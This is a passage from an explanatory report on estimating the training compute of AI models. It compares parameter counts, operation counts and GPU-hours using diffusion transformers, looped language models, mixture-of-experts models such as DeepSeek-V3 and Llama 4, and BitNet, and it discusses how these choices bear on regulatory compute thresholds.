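The church model is only 7% smaller than the bedroom model but produces images 6.4 times as fast, because it takes half as many steps and each step is 3.2 times as fast. The church model works on a grid of 32 × 32 positions and the bedroom model on one of 64 × 64, so the bedroom model's convolutions apply their parameters at four times as many positions. The three models with 274 million parameters have the same design and run at the same number of steps per second, so the CelebA-HQ model is slower than the other two only because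 it takes more steps.

This split depends on the church model's step count, which is uncertain. The compute table lists 100 steps, but another table in the paper lists 200 for what appears to be the same model, with the same FID of 4.02. If the speed of 6.80 images per second was measured at 200 steps, the whole 6.4-fold difference comes from the time per step. The paper also lists the church model's parameter count as 294 million in one place and 256 million in another.

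The CelebA-HQ model is the slowest of the four to use but took the least compute to train. The bedroom model has the same architecture but took four times as many V100-days to train, mainly because it processed 91 million images instead of 20 million. Ranking the four models by sampling steps or speed would therefore give a badly wrong order for their training compute.

GPU-days are also an approximate measure of training compute. The bedroom and FFHQ models have the same architecture, so each training image should need the same number of operations. But the published settings imply 0.66 V100-days per million images for the bedroom model and 0.97 for the FFHQ model, almost 50% more, even though the same laboratory trained both on the same type of chip.

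The totals in the table also leave out the autoencoder, which Rombach and colleagues list separately at 29 V100-days for the version in the CelebA-HQ model. Adding it raises that model's total from 14.4 to about 43 V100-days. Listing it separately is reasonable because they trained the autoencoder once and reused it for several models. But Epoch AI counts any pretrained model that the final one builds on, so by its rule the total should include the autoencoder.

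### Operations and energy

Some recent work still relies on proxies. In *Vision-centric generative AI models*, Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) compare parameter counts with image quality and find that larger models sometimes do worse. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, for example, a GAN with 166 million parameters had a better FID (2.32) than an autoregressive model with 208 million (3.48). For computation, they plot operations per second against power use, which shows how efficiently a chip runs a model but not the number of operations per image.

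Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, do calculate that total, from the architecture:

FLOP per image = text encoding + (steps × one denoising pass) + decoding

Like Epoch AI, they count a multiply-add as two FLOP, and they double the denoising term for classifier-free guidance. Denoising accounted for over 90% of the operations in the three transformer-based generators they broke down this way, even with only ten steps, so they ignore the other two terms when predicting energy.

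Their formulas also show that two operations per parameter can be a poor guide for these transformers. Qwen-Image, the largest model they tested, has 20 billion parameters, so this rule gives 4 × 10^10 FLOP per token in a forward pass, while the detailed formula gives about 1.4 × 10^10. The model has separate parameters for text and image tokens, and each token passes through only one set. Other parameters adjust the network to the current noise level and need to be applied only once per pass, not once per token.

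Iyengar and colleagues then compared their operation counts with the measured energy use of NVIDIA GPUs. They varied the number of steps from 10 to 50 and the resolution from 256 × 256 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, switched guidance on and off, and tried 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic where memory allowed. On the A100, energy use rose almost in proportion to operations, with exponents between 0.97 and 0.99 for the three transformer-based models, so doubling the operations raises energy use by 96–99%.

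The relationship holds only for a given chip and number format. The same operations took about seven times as much energy in 32-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as much on an A6000, a workstation GPU, as on an A100. An energy figure without those details is therefore no more useful than a GPU-day count that doesn't name the GPU. The measurements came from software that samples the GPU's power once a second, and Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that such software can deviate from external meters.

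Resolution also affects energy use. Qwen-Image used 0.051 watt-hours for a 256 × 256 image in ten unguided steps and 3.58 watt-hours for a 1,024 × 1,024 image in 50 guided steps. That is a factor of 70, not the three orders of magnitude that Iyengar and colleagues describe. By their formula, the larger image required about 170 times as many operations, so the smaller one used more than twice as much energy per operation. They suggest that moving data in memory and other fixed overheads account for a larger share of energy use at low resolution.

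These measurements cover only the use of finished models. One can estimate training compute from the architecture-based count by multiplying the count for one denoising pass by three and by the number of training examples, if the developer has disclosed that number. The energy relationship may not hold for training, because Iyengar and colleagues generated one image at a time, while training processes images in large batches across many chips.

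## Image transformers and looped models: equal parameters, unequal computation

The formula 6 × N × D assumes that a model uses each parameter once per token. But image models and a growing number of language models use the same parameters many times on one input. The parameter count doesn't include this repetition, so two models of equal size can differ in computation by a factor of ten or more.

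### How a parameter gets used more than once

The sliding filters of convolutional networks such as AlexNet are the simplest case. A 3 × 3 filter has nine parameters and fits in 6 × 6 = 36 positions on a greyscale image of 8 × 8 pixels. It takes nine multiply-adds at each position, so it needs 324 in total, or 648 FLOP. On a 16 × 16 image, the same filter fits in 14 × 14 = 196 positions and needs 1,764 multiply-adds, or 3,528 FLOP. The computation is 5.4 times as large, but the filter still has nine parameters. In larger images, where the edges matter less, each doubling of width and height multiplies the computation by about four.

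An image transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into one token. Most of its parameters act on every token. Halving the side length of the patches gives four times as many tokens and at least four times the computation, but changes the size of only the layers that read and write the patches.

A looped model passes the data through a block of layers and repeatedly feeds the output back into the same block. Four passes through the block take as much computation as four separate blocks of that size, but the parameter count includes the block only once.

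### Twelve diffusion transformers

The clearest measurements of the effect of patch size are in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), which introduced the Diffusion Transformer (DiT). Peebles and Xie built DiT in four sizes (S, B, L and XL), each with three patch sizes. An autoencoder first compressed each 256 × 256-pixel image to a 32 × 32 grid, so square patches 8, 4 and 2 positions wide gave 16, 64 and 256 tokens. All 12 models trained with the same settings for 400,000 steps, with 256 images per step.

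The table gives the billions of multiply-adds in one forward pass, with the FID after training in brackets (lower is better).

| Size | Parameters | Patch side 8 | Patch side 4 | Patch side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 33 million | 0.36 (153.6) | 1.41 (100.4) | 6.06 (68.4) |
| B | 130 million | 1.42 (122.7) | 5.56 (68.4) | 23.01 (43.5) |
| L | 458 million | 5.01 (118.9) | 19.70 (45.6) | 80.71 (23.3) |
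| XL | 675 million | 7.39 (106.4) | 29.05 (43.0) | 118.64 (19.5) |

Along each row, the number of parameters changes by less than 1% while the computation rises about 16-fold, and the images improve greatly. Doubling the width and height of the images also increases computation without adding parameters. An XL model for 512 × 512-pixel images still has 675 million parameters but needs 524.6 billion multiply-adds per pass.

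Peebles and Xie plotted FID against computation and concluded that operations, more than parameters, determine quality. Their figures support this, since across the 12 models FID correlates at −0.93 with the logarithm of operations per pass and at only −0.47 with the logarithm of parameters. The S model with the smallest patches and the B model with medium patches have the same FID and need about the same computation, although B has four times as many parameters.

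The largest patches fit the pattern less well. The XL model with the largest patches scores worse than the S model with medium patches, even though the S model has a twentieth of the parameters and needs a fifth of the operations. The largest patches produce only sixteen tokens per image, which may be too few to describe it in detail.

How the model receives the noise level and class label also matters. One version of the XL model with the smallest patches adds them as two extra tokens. It has 449 million parameters, needs 119.4 billion multiply-adds, and reaches an FID of 35.2. The standard version uses them to adjust every layer. It has 675 million parameters, needs slightly fewer multiply-adds, and reaches a much better FID of 19.5. Most of the additional parameters act once per image instead of once per token, so they add almost nothing to the computation.

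Extra computation during sampling did not make up for a smaller network. Peebles and Xie ran the L model for 1,000 sampling steps and the XL model for 128, both with the smallest patches. L used five times as many operations per image but still had a worse FID, 25.9 against 23.7 for XL, with both scores measured on a smaller sample of images.

*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of extra tokens even more clearly. Its appendix on compute accounting compares a 131-million-parameter model with and without 32 extra tokens that carry the class label. Each token adds 768 parameters, for a total of 24,576, or 0.02% of the model's parameters. The computation for a forward pass rises from 46.897 to 50.949 billion FLOP, almost 9%.

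The new parameters account for hardly any of that computation. The tokens enter at the fifth of 12 layers, and applying the existing parameters to them in the last eight layers takes about 3.6 billion FLOP. Attention accounts for the other 0.4 billion or so. The change improved the FID from 8.07 to 6.17.

### One operation or two

Peebles and Xie label their counts "Gflops", but they count each multiply-add as one operation, so their figures should be doubled under Epoch AI's convention. Liang and colleagues do this, listing the largest DiT for 256 × 256-pixel images at 238 billion FLOP instead of the published 119 billion.

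The model's dimensions confirm the correction. It has 28 layers and represents each token with 1,152 numbers. About 446 million of its parameters act on every token, so 256 tokens require 114 billion multiplications. Attention adds 4.2 billion, and the parameters that act once per image add 0.2 billion. The total of 118.4 billion multiplications almost exactly matches the published figure, without counting any additions. Peebles and Xie also list 1,120 "Gflops" for the 256 × 256 model of Dhariwal and Nichol. The training speeds in the previous section gave 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP for that model, about twice as much.

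The factor of two also applies to training compute. Peebles and Xie trained their largest model for seven million steps of 256 images. At the equivalent of three forward passes per image, this takes 6.4 × 10^20 multiply-adds, or 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The parameter-based formula gives 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP if each patch counts as a token, because it wrongly counts every parameter as applied to every patch. If each image counts as one token, the formula gives 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP, 176 times too low.

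Researchers convert between the two conventions in both directions. Huang and Sun (2026), in *CaloArt*, use a DiT-style model to simulate particle showers in a physics detector. They measured its computation with DeepSpeed, which counts a multiply-add as two operations, and then halved the result to match DiT. Either convention works if everyone in a comparison follows it, but mixing them can change the ranking. The L-size model of Liang and colleagues needs 177 billion FLOP per pass, which looks like 49% more than DiT's published 119 billion but is about a quarter less than the 238 billion DiT needs when a multiply-add counts as two operations.

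### Parameters, operations and speed

Well before diffusion transformers, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) warned in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* that parameter counts are a poor proxy for a model's complexity and hardware requirements. They argued that a large model that runs quickly on modest hardware is better than a small one that runs slowly, and worried that counting parameters discouraged researchers from making good use of modern chips.

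Their own models illustrate the problem. On one NVIDIA Volta GPU, a model with 47 million parameters took 47 hours to train, while one with 151 million took 12 hours. Counting repeats, the smaller model processed about 4.5 billion characters and the larger one about 1.4 billion words. The larger model stored 400 numbers for each of 267,735 words, so 107 million of its parameters were word vectors, most of which are not used to process any given word. Its design was also about three times as fast as the smaller model's in a direct test.

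Three years later, *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) systematically compared parameters, operations and speed. It showed that any two of these measures can rank models differently, so researchers can make a method look efficient by choosing the measure that favours it.

A Vision Transformer, an image classifier that also works on patches, can have more parameters and need far less computation. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the base version has 86.5 million parameters and needs 78.5 billion multiply-adds per image. With patches of 64 × 64 pixels, it needs 0.93 billion, 84 times fewer, even though it has 95.3 million parameters because larger patches take more parameters to read.

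ByT5, a language model that reads individual bytes instead of pieces of words, needs almost no embedding table. Its developers used the saved parameters to enlarge the rest of the network, so that the total parameter count matched an ordinary model's. Those parameters require far more computation there than in an embedding table, so ByT5 was substantially slower than the ordinary model of the same size.

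Models that use a similar number of operations can run at different speeds when hardware suits one design better than another. For example, image classifiers of the EfficientNet family process fewer images per second than those of the RegNet family at a similar number of operations. Depth can also make a model slower. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer Vision Transformer with a wider one that had fewer layers but similar numbers of parameters and operations. The deep model looked clearly better by either count, but much of its advantage disappeared when they measured time. A chip has to finish one layer before starting the next, and it can do more of a wide layer's work at once. Because GPU-days measure time, they can overstate the computation of a deep, narrow model relative to a wide one, even when both train on the same chip.

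Matching models by operations doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The Perceiver IO paper compared its 425-million-parameter model with a version of the language model BERT cut to 20 million parameters to equalise the computation. That left BERT with too little capacity to compete. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting all the measures but consider parameter count the most misleading one to use alone.

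### Language models that repeat their layers

The Universal Transformer applied the same layer repeatedly as early as 2018. In the comparison by Dehghani and colleagues, it performed well for its number of parameters but poorly for its number of operations. Developers have since trained looped language models on trillions of tokens, enough for the difference between parameter count and computation to matter in estimates of training compute.

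For these models, the parameter-based formula needs one more term:

C = 6 × (N_once + r × N_loop) × D

A looped model has N_once parameters outside the loop and N_loop inside it, and the loop runs r times. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) uses this split to build models with different parameter counts but almost the same computation. Each looped model has two layers before the loop and two after it. The loop itself has eight layers run twice, four layers run four times, or two layers run eight times. Every token therefore passes through 20 layers, but the looped models have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of an ordinary 20-layer model.

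Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, shows how large the correction can be. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers. The team first ran all 24 layers eight times per token, but reduced this to four when training became unstable. The table applies the formula with and without counting the repeated passes.

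| Training stage | Tokens | Loops | FLOP, counting layers once | FLOP, counting every loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00 trillion | 8 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Later | 4.72 trillion | 4 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Total | 7.72 trillion | | 6.5 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^23 |

Ignoring the loops makes the estimate 5.6 times too low and puts it below 10^23 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's guidelines that the corrected total exceeds. That total is still approximate. Excluding the embedding table would lower it by at most 7%. Including attention would raise it by more, because Ouro represents each token with only 2,048 numbers. By the textbook ratio from the first section, attention adds up to 25% for the first six trillion tokens of training, which used passages of about 4,000 tokens. It adds up to 100% for the later passages of about 16,000 tokens.

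Estimating training computation can require the history of the run as well as the finished model, because the number of layers or loops may change during training. Zhu and colleagues made a 2.6-billion-parameter version by duplicating the 24 layers after the first three trillion tokens and continuing with 48. Applying the final size to all the tokens and ignoring the loops gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while counting the loops and the size at each stage gives 5.0 × 10^23. *UpLoop* (2026) proposes training a shallow model first and using the computation this saves to run loops later.

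The correction also changes how efficient Ouro looks. Its developers compare the 1.4-billion-parameter version with Qwen3-4B, a dense four-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Ouro scored higher on four of 12 benchmarks, including 82.4 against 59.6 on a mathematics test, and trailed by at most six points on the others. Under the simple formula, Ouro appears to have used less than 8% of Qwen's training compute, but counting the loops raises the share to about 42%. Most of the remaining difference comes from Ouro's shorter training, since with four loops it needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters.

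In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can use more computation on harder problems by running its loop more times. Its results on reasoning tests improved with added computation, up to a load equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model.

Developers have a reason to increase the number of loops in training too. In experiments with models of 140 and 370 million parameters, *Parcae* (2026) found that the best use of a larger compute budget was to increase the loops and the training data together. A developer who followed that result would use more computation to train a model with the same number of parameters.

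Much larger models now use looping. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and runs a block of its layers twice. Z.ai compared its intelligence to that of models with two to three trillion parameters, but *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that the release contained no benchmark scores for the model. Running part of a network twice can no more than double its computation, so an outsider who overlooked the loop would underestimate the training compute by at most a factor of two.

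That bound depends on knowing the number of loops. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also a looped model. If a developer disclosed a dense model's parameter and token counts but not its number of loops, the usual formula would give only a lower bound on the model's training compute.

### What parameter counts are good for

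Parameter counts do have advantages over the alternatives. Anyone with a copy of a model can count its parameters exactly, and the count doesn't depend on the chip, the software or the developer's skill in using them. Counting parameters also avoids the dispute over whether a multiply-add is one operation or two.

Parameter count is most informative about the memory needed to store a model. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller Ouro model takes up 2.8 gigabytes whether it runs its layers once or eight times. Merity and colleagues accept parameter count as a suitable measure for models that must fit on small devices and for those so large that storing them takes substantial resources. The count is less useful for memory during training, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every loop. Dehghani and colleagues note that sharing parameters may therefore save little training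 memory.

A model's parameter count may also indicate how much it can memorise. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Looping improved a model's ability to combine facts but not the number of facts it could store. Counting the parameters once, rather than once per loop, is therefore the better guide to memorisation.

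Within one family of dense models, parameter counts can also be used to estimate relative computation. Among the diffusion transformers with the smallest patches, the XL model has 20.5 times as many parameters as the S model and needs 19.6 times as many operations. If both train on the same number of images, the ratio of their parameter counts matches the ratio of their training compute to within about 5%.

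## DeepSeek-V3: total parameters, active parameters and 8-bit arithmetic

A looped model uses its parameters several times per token, so its parameter count makes the training compute look too small. Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the full count makes the training compute look far too large. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which complicates the estimate from GPU-hours.

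### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has an attention stage and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and usually holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 61 layers, of which the first three are ordinary. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts. The computer handles a token in four steps:

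1. It compares the token's numerical representation with a list of numbers for each routed expert, which gives every expert a score.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It runs the token through those eight and the shared expert.
4. It adds up the outputs, weighting the eight routed ones by their scores.

Based on the published dimensions, each expert has about 44 million parameters. The experts together have about 656 billion, or 98% of the model, and a single token uses about 23 billion of these. The remaining 14 billion or so are in attention, the ordinary layers and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. Each token uses nine experts per layer, though not always the same nine, so the computation per token stays the same.

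Training adjusts all 671 billion parameters over the run. But each routed expert processes only one token in 32 on average, so most of the parameters are used in only a small share of the arithmetic.

Uneven routing can still waste GPU time, because other chips sit idle until the chips holding popular experts finish. After each training step, DeepSeek's software made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be selected and underloaded ones more likely. Better balance reduces GPU-hours without changing the number of operations.

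### Two parameter counts on either side of a threshold

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives very different totals for the two parameter counts:

Active parameters: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Total parameters: 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting total parameters gives a compute estimate 18 times the one from active parameters, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations lies between the two. The estimate from active parameters is correct, and both Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues specify active parameters for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

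DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives a fuller count of about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. That makes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run. Based on the model's dimensions, comparing tokens in attention adds about 31 billion FLOP per token and leaving out the embedding table removes a few billion, which accounts for the difference.

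Even the 250 billion figure appears to cover only the main model. During training, an extra layer, which DeepSeek discards for ordinary use, also predicted the token after the next one. Calculated from the same dimensions, this layer would add about 4% to the computation.

After the main run, DeepSeek trained the model on longer passages, first of about 32,000 tokens and then of about 128,000. The batch sizes and step counts imply 126 billion tokens in total, for which the formula gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Including attention raises this nearly fourfold, to about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 3% of the main run's compute.

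### Training with 8-bit numbers

Erben and colleagues give a rule of thumb that halving the number of bits in a number format doubles a chip's operations per second. Using fewer bits also reduces precision. DeepSeek's 8-bit format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and three for the digits. It can represent only eight values between one power of two and the next, and its range is limited.

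DeepSeek therefore rescaled the numbers in small groups, so that one unusually large value would not reduce the precision of thousands of others. Summing the products also lost precision, because the H800, the NVIDIA GPU that DeepSeek used, keeps only about 14 bits when it adds 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this error, DeepSeek's software moved the partial sums into 32-bit registers after every 128 products.

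Some calculations, including attention and the final output layer, stayed in 16 or 32 bits. Based on the model's dimensions, about 85% of the operations used 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek compared this method with 16-bit training on two smaller models, using about one trillion tokens, and found that the loss differed by less than 0.25%.

This is some evidence that an 8-bit operation contributes about as much to training as a 16-bit one. It supports Epoch AI's practice of counting operations equally whatever their format. The format still matters for the hardware-based estimate.

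### What the H800-hours imply

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training. These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs. Dividing the formula's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the main run's GPU-hours gives an average of 343 TFLOP/s per GPU.

The H800 peaks at about 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so 343 TFLOP/s is 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak. Including attention raises the speed to 385 TFLOP/s, or 39% and 19%. Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 38.94%, which they measured against the 16-bit peak even though most of the arithmetic was 8-bit. Multiplying that percentage by the 8-bit peak and the GPU time would give 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct figure.

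The same error can occur when an outsider has to assume a utilisation rate. The table applies a range of 30–50%, which Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, to the 2.664 million GPU-hours.

| Assumed peak speed of the H800 | Utilisation 0.3 | Utilisation 0.4 | Utilisation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 989 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 1,979 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | 5.7 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |

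The true total falls within the range in the 16-bit row, while every figure in the 8-bit row is too high. An outsider who knew that DeepSeek trained in 8-bit would therefore get a worse estimate than one who wrongly assumed 16-bit, unless they also assumed lower utilisation. At 60% utilisation, the top of the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical, the 8-bit estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold.

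Neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak is the right comparison for a run that mixes the two formats. If 85% of the operations had run at the full 8-bit speed and the rest at the full 16-bit speed, the average would have been about 1,730 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek's 385 TFLOP/s is 22% of that average.

Several things kept the chips below their peak speed. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for communication. Pipeline bubbles took about two seconds of every 20-second training step, and moving partial sums and rescaling numbers added delays.

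Reported utilisation also depends on how developers count the computation in attention. Zhao and colleagues report 43.73% when they count every pair of tokens and 38.94% when they exclude the pairs that the model ignores.

The agreement between DeepSeek's hours and its operation count is weaker evidence than it looks. The report gives a rate of 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying this by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly 2.664 million hours. DeepSeek probably calculated the total from the training speed instead of adding up logged time, so the figure may omit downtime. The company says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but the run could still have lost hours to hardware failures.

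GPU-hours give a good comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's model took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours and, by the formula, 11.5 times as many operations. The two ratios match partly by luck, because DeepSeek's chips, working mostly in 8-bit, averaged almost the same speed as Meta's did in 16-bit. Ranking the models by total parameters would have put them in the wrong order, since DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many as Meta's model.

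DeepSeek's base model used less than a tenth of the 405B model's training compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat the larger model on most benchmarks, including a mathematics test on which it scored 61.6 against 49.0.

### Dense and sparse peak speeds

A chip can have two peak speeds for the same number format. Some NVIDIA GPUs can skip multiplications by zero if every group of four parameters contains two zeros. The "sparse" peak counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, so it is twice the ordinary, or "dense", peak.

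This sparsity differs from that of a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3's router leaves whole experts unused, but the chips perform ordinary dense multiplication within the selected experts, so the dense peak is the right one to use. Using the sparse 8-bit peak, about 3,960 TFLOP/s, at 40% utilisation would give 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the correct total and above the EU's threshold.

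Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on non-zero parameters. For the hardware-based estimate, they recommend using the peak speed that corresponds to the sparsity pattern. If they mean the sparse peak, the two recommendations conflict, because the sparse peak includes operations on zeros. For a run that used the pattern, the hardware-based estimate would then be twice the estimate from counting operations. Using the dense peak would avoid this.

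Formats shorter than 8 bits widen the possible error further. By the rule that halving the bits doubles the speed, a chip's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic would be four times its 16-bit peak. The format of a released model doesn't show which peak applies to its training, because developers often compress parameters afterward. Meta, for example, released Llama 4 Scout with 16-bit parameters and provided code to reduce them to four bits. This compression makes the model easier to run but doesn't change its training compute.

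### Llama 4: equal active parameters, different training runs

Meta's first mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, both use 17 billion parameters per token. Scout has 16 experts and Maverick has 128, so Maverick has far more parameters in total. The token counts and H100-hours in the table come from Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a web page that reproduces much of Meta's model card. The last two rows are calculated with the usual formula.

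| | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Training tokens | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion |
| H100-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million |
| FLOP, from active parameters | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| FLOP, from total parameters | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |

An estimate based on total parameters implies that Maverick took twice as many operations to train as Scout, when it took roughly half as many. It also puts both models above 10^25 FLOP, while an estimate based on active parameters puts both below. Scout used 2.1 times as many H100-hours as Maverick, which overstates the difference in operations, a factor of 1.8.

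The formula and the hours imply average speeds of 227 TFLOP/s for Scout and 262 for Maverick, or 23% and 26% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Scout's figure may be lower partly because the formula omits the computation used to compare tokens in attention. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says Scout's training used passages of up to 256,000 tokens.

Meta trained Behemoth, a much larger model in the same family, in 8-bit and achieved 390 TFLOP/s per GPU. Behemoth uses 288 billion of its nearly two trillion parameters per token. If it processed 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the data mixture Meta describes, the formula gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP with active parameters and about 3.6 × 10^26 with total parameters. The second figure is above the 10^26 threshold in some American laws.

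Maverick was trained with less compute than Scout but scored higher on nearly all the benchmarks in Meta's comparison, including a mathematics test (61.2 against 50.3). Its extra experts may have helped by giving it more room to store information.

Distillation may also have helped Maverick, which was trained partly on Behemoth's predictions. One forward pass through Behemoth takes about 576 billion FLOP per token, over five times as much as a full training step for Maverick. Counting these passes for all 22 trillion tokens would raise Maverick's total from 2.2 × 10^24 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta was already running most of them to train Behemoth, so including those in both models' totals would count the same work twice.

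### BitNet and the factor of 0.16

*BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft Research and several universities, goes well below 8 bits by restricting most of a language model's parameters to +1 or −1. A later version, BitNet b1.58, also allows zero and is named for the 1.58 bits needed to distinguish three values.

Multiplying a number by +1 or −1 only keeps or reverses its sign, so in principle a chip needs only additions for these parameters. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula 6 × N × D could therefore fall to as little as 0.16. A developer using 0.16 would report 37.5 times less training compute than one using 6.

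The figure comes from estimates of energy use. Wang and colleagues calculated that the matrix multiplications in a 30-billion-parameter transformer would use 7.66 joules to process 512 tokens with 16-bit arithmetic, while those in BitNet would use 0.20 joules, about 38 times less. Erben and colleagues divided six by this ratio to get 0.16.

Energy is a poor substitute for an operation count here because most of the saving comes from operations that each use less energy. In the energy model that Wang and colleagues used, a 16-bit floating-point addition takes 0.16 picojoules on a chip made with a 7-nanometre process, and an 8-bit integer addition takes 0.007. Switching from the 16-bit to the 8-bit operation therefore saves 96% of the energy for the same number of additions.

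The factor also changes with the comparison. The table applies the same method to other energy estimates for BitNet.

| BitNet model and comparison | Energy ratio | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 7 nm chip, against 16-bit | 38 | 0.16 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, 7 nm chip, against 16-bit | 28 | 0.21 |
| 30 billion parameters, 45 nm chip, against 16-bit | 32 | 0.19 |
| 30 billion parameters, 7 nm chip, against 32-bit | 130 | 0.05 |

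*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), which introduced BitNet b1.58, estimates a 71.4-fold saving on 7-nanometre chips. That would make the factor 0.08. A measure of training compute shouldn't depend on a chip's manufacturing process or a different model's format.

The estimates also apply to running a finished model, whereas the factor of six applies to training. BitNet's developers keep a high-precision copy of every parameter during training, because a single update is usually too small to turn −1 into +1. The updates accumulate in this copy, and the computer rounds it to the permitted values in each forward pass. *Sherry* (2026), which introduces a more compact three-valued format, describes the same procedure and notes that developers discard the high-precision copy after training.

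Counting the operations gives a much higher factor than 0.16. Removing the multiplications would reduce the forward pass from two operations per parameter to one. The half of the backward pass that also multiplies by the restricted parameters could be reduced in the same way. The other half multiplies error signals by the layer's inputs, neither of which is limited to +1 and −1, so it still needs two operations per parameter. The total is four operations per parameter per token, even if the hardware takes full advantage of the design.

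*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPUs generally lack fast built-in support for multiplying BitNet's three-valued parameters by 8-bit numbers. Software that runs finished models may perform the multiplications anyway. *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026), on a speech-recognition model, describes unpacking the parameters into 8-bit integers and using ordinary multiply-add instructions. Storing each parameter in two bits still saves time because the processor reads less data from memory. If training also performs the multiplications, the factor stays at six.

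Wang and colleagues object to using FLOP for 1-bit models because most of the computation in running them is integer arithmetic. A literal count of floating-point operations would omit BitNet's integer forward pass but include its backward pass, which uses about four floating-point operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI avoids the problem by counting integer operations when they replace floating-point ones.

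Ma and colleagues' largest BitNet model has two billion parameters and trained on four trillion tokens. Its training compute is 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP with a factor of six and 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP with a factor of 0.16. It averaged 54.2 on their benchmarks, close to the 55.2 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, an ordinary model that trained on 18 trillion tokens. With a factor of six for both models, BitNet used about 30% of Qwen's training compute. Applying 0.16 to BitNet alone would reduce that to less than 1% and make the design look far more efficient than it is.

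Both totals for this small model are far below 10^25, but the choice of factor could determine whether a larger model is counted as reaching it. With a factor of 0.16, a developer could perform up to 3.75 × 10^26 operations before reporting 10^25. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations a BitNet run actually performs, which would rule out their own figure of 0.16.

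## AlphaGo Zero and reasoning models: computation spent generating training data

Most of the models discussed so far learned from data that existed before training began, so their training passes accounted for nearly all the computation. Some systems produce their own training data as they learn, which can take far more computation than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the extreme case because it used no human games and improved by playing against itself.

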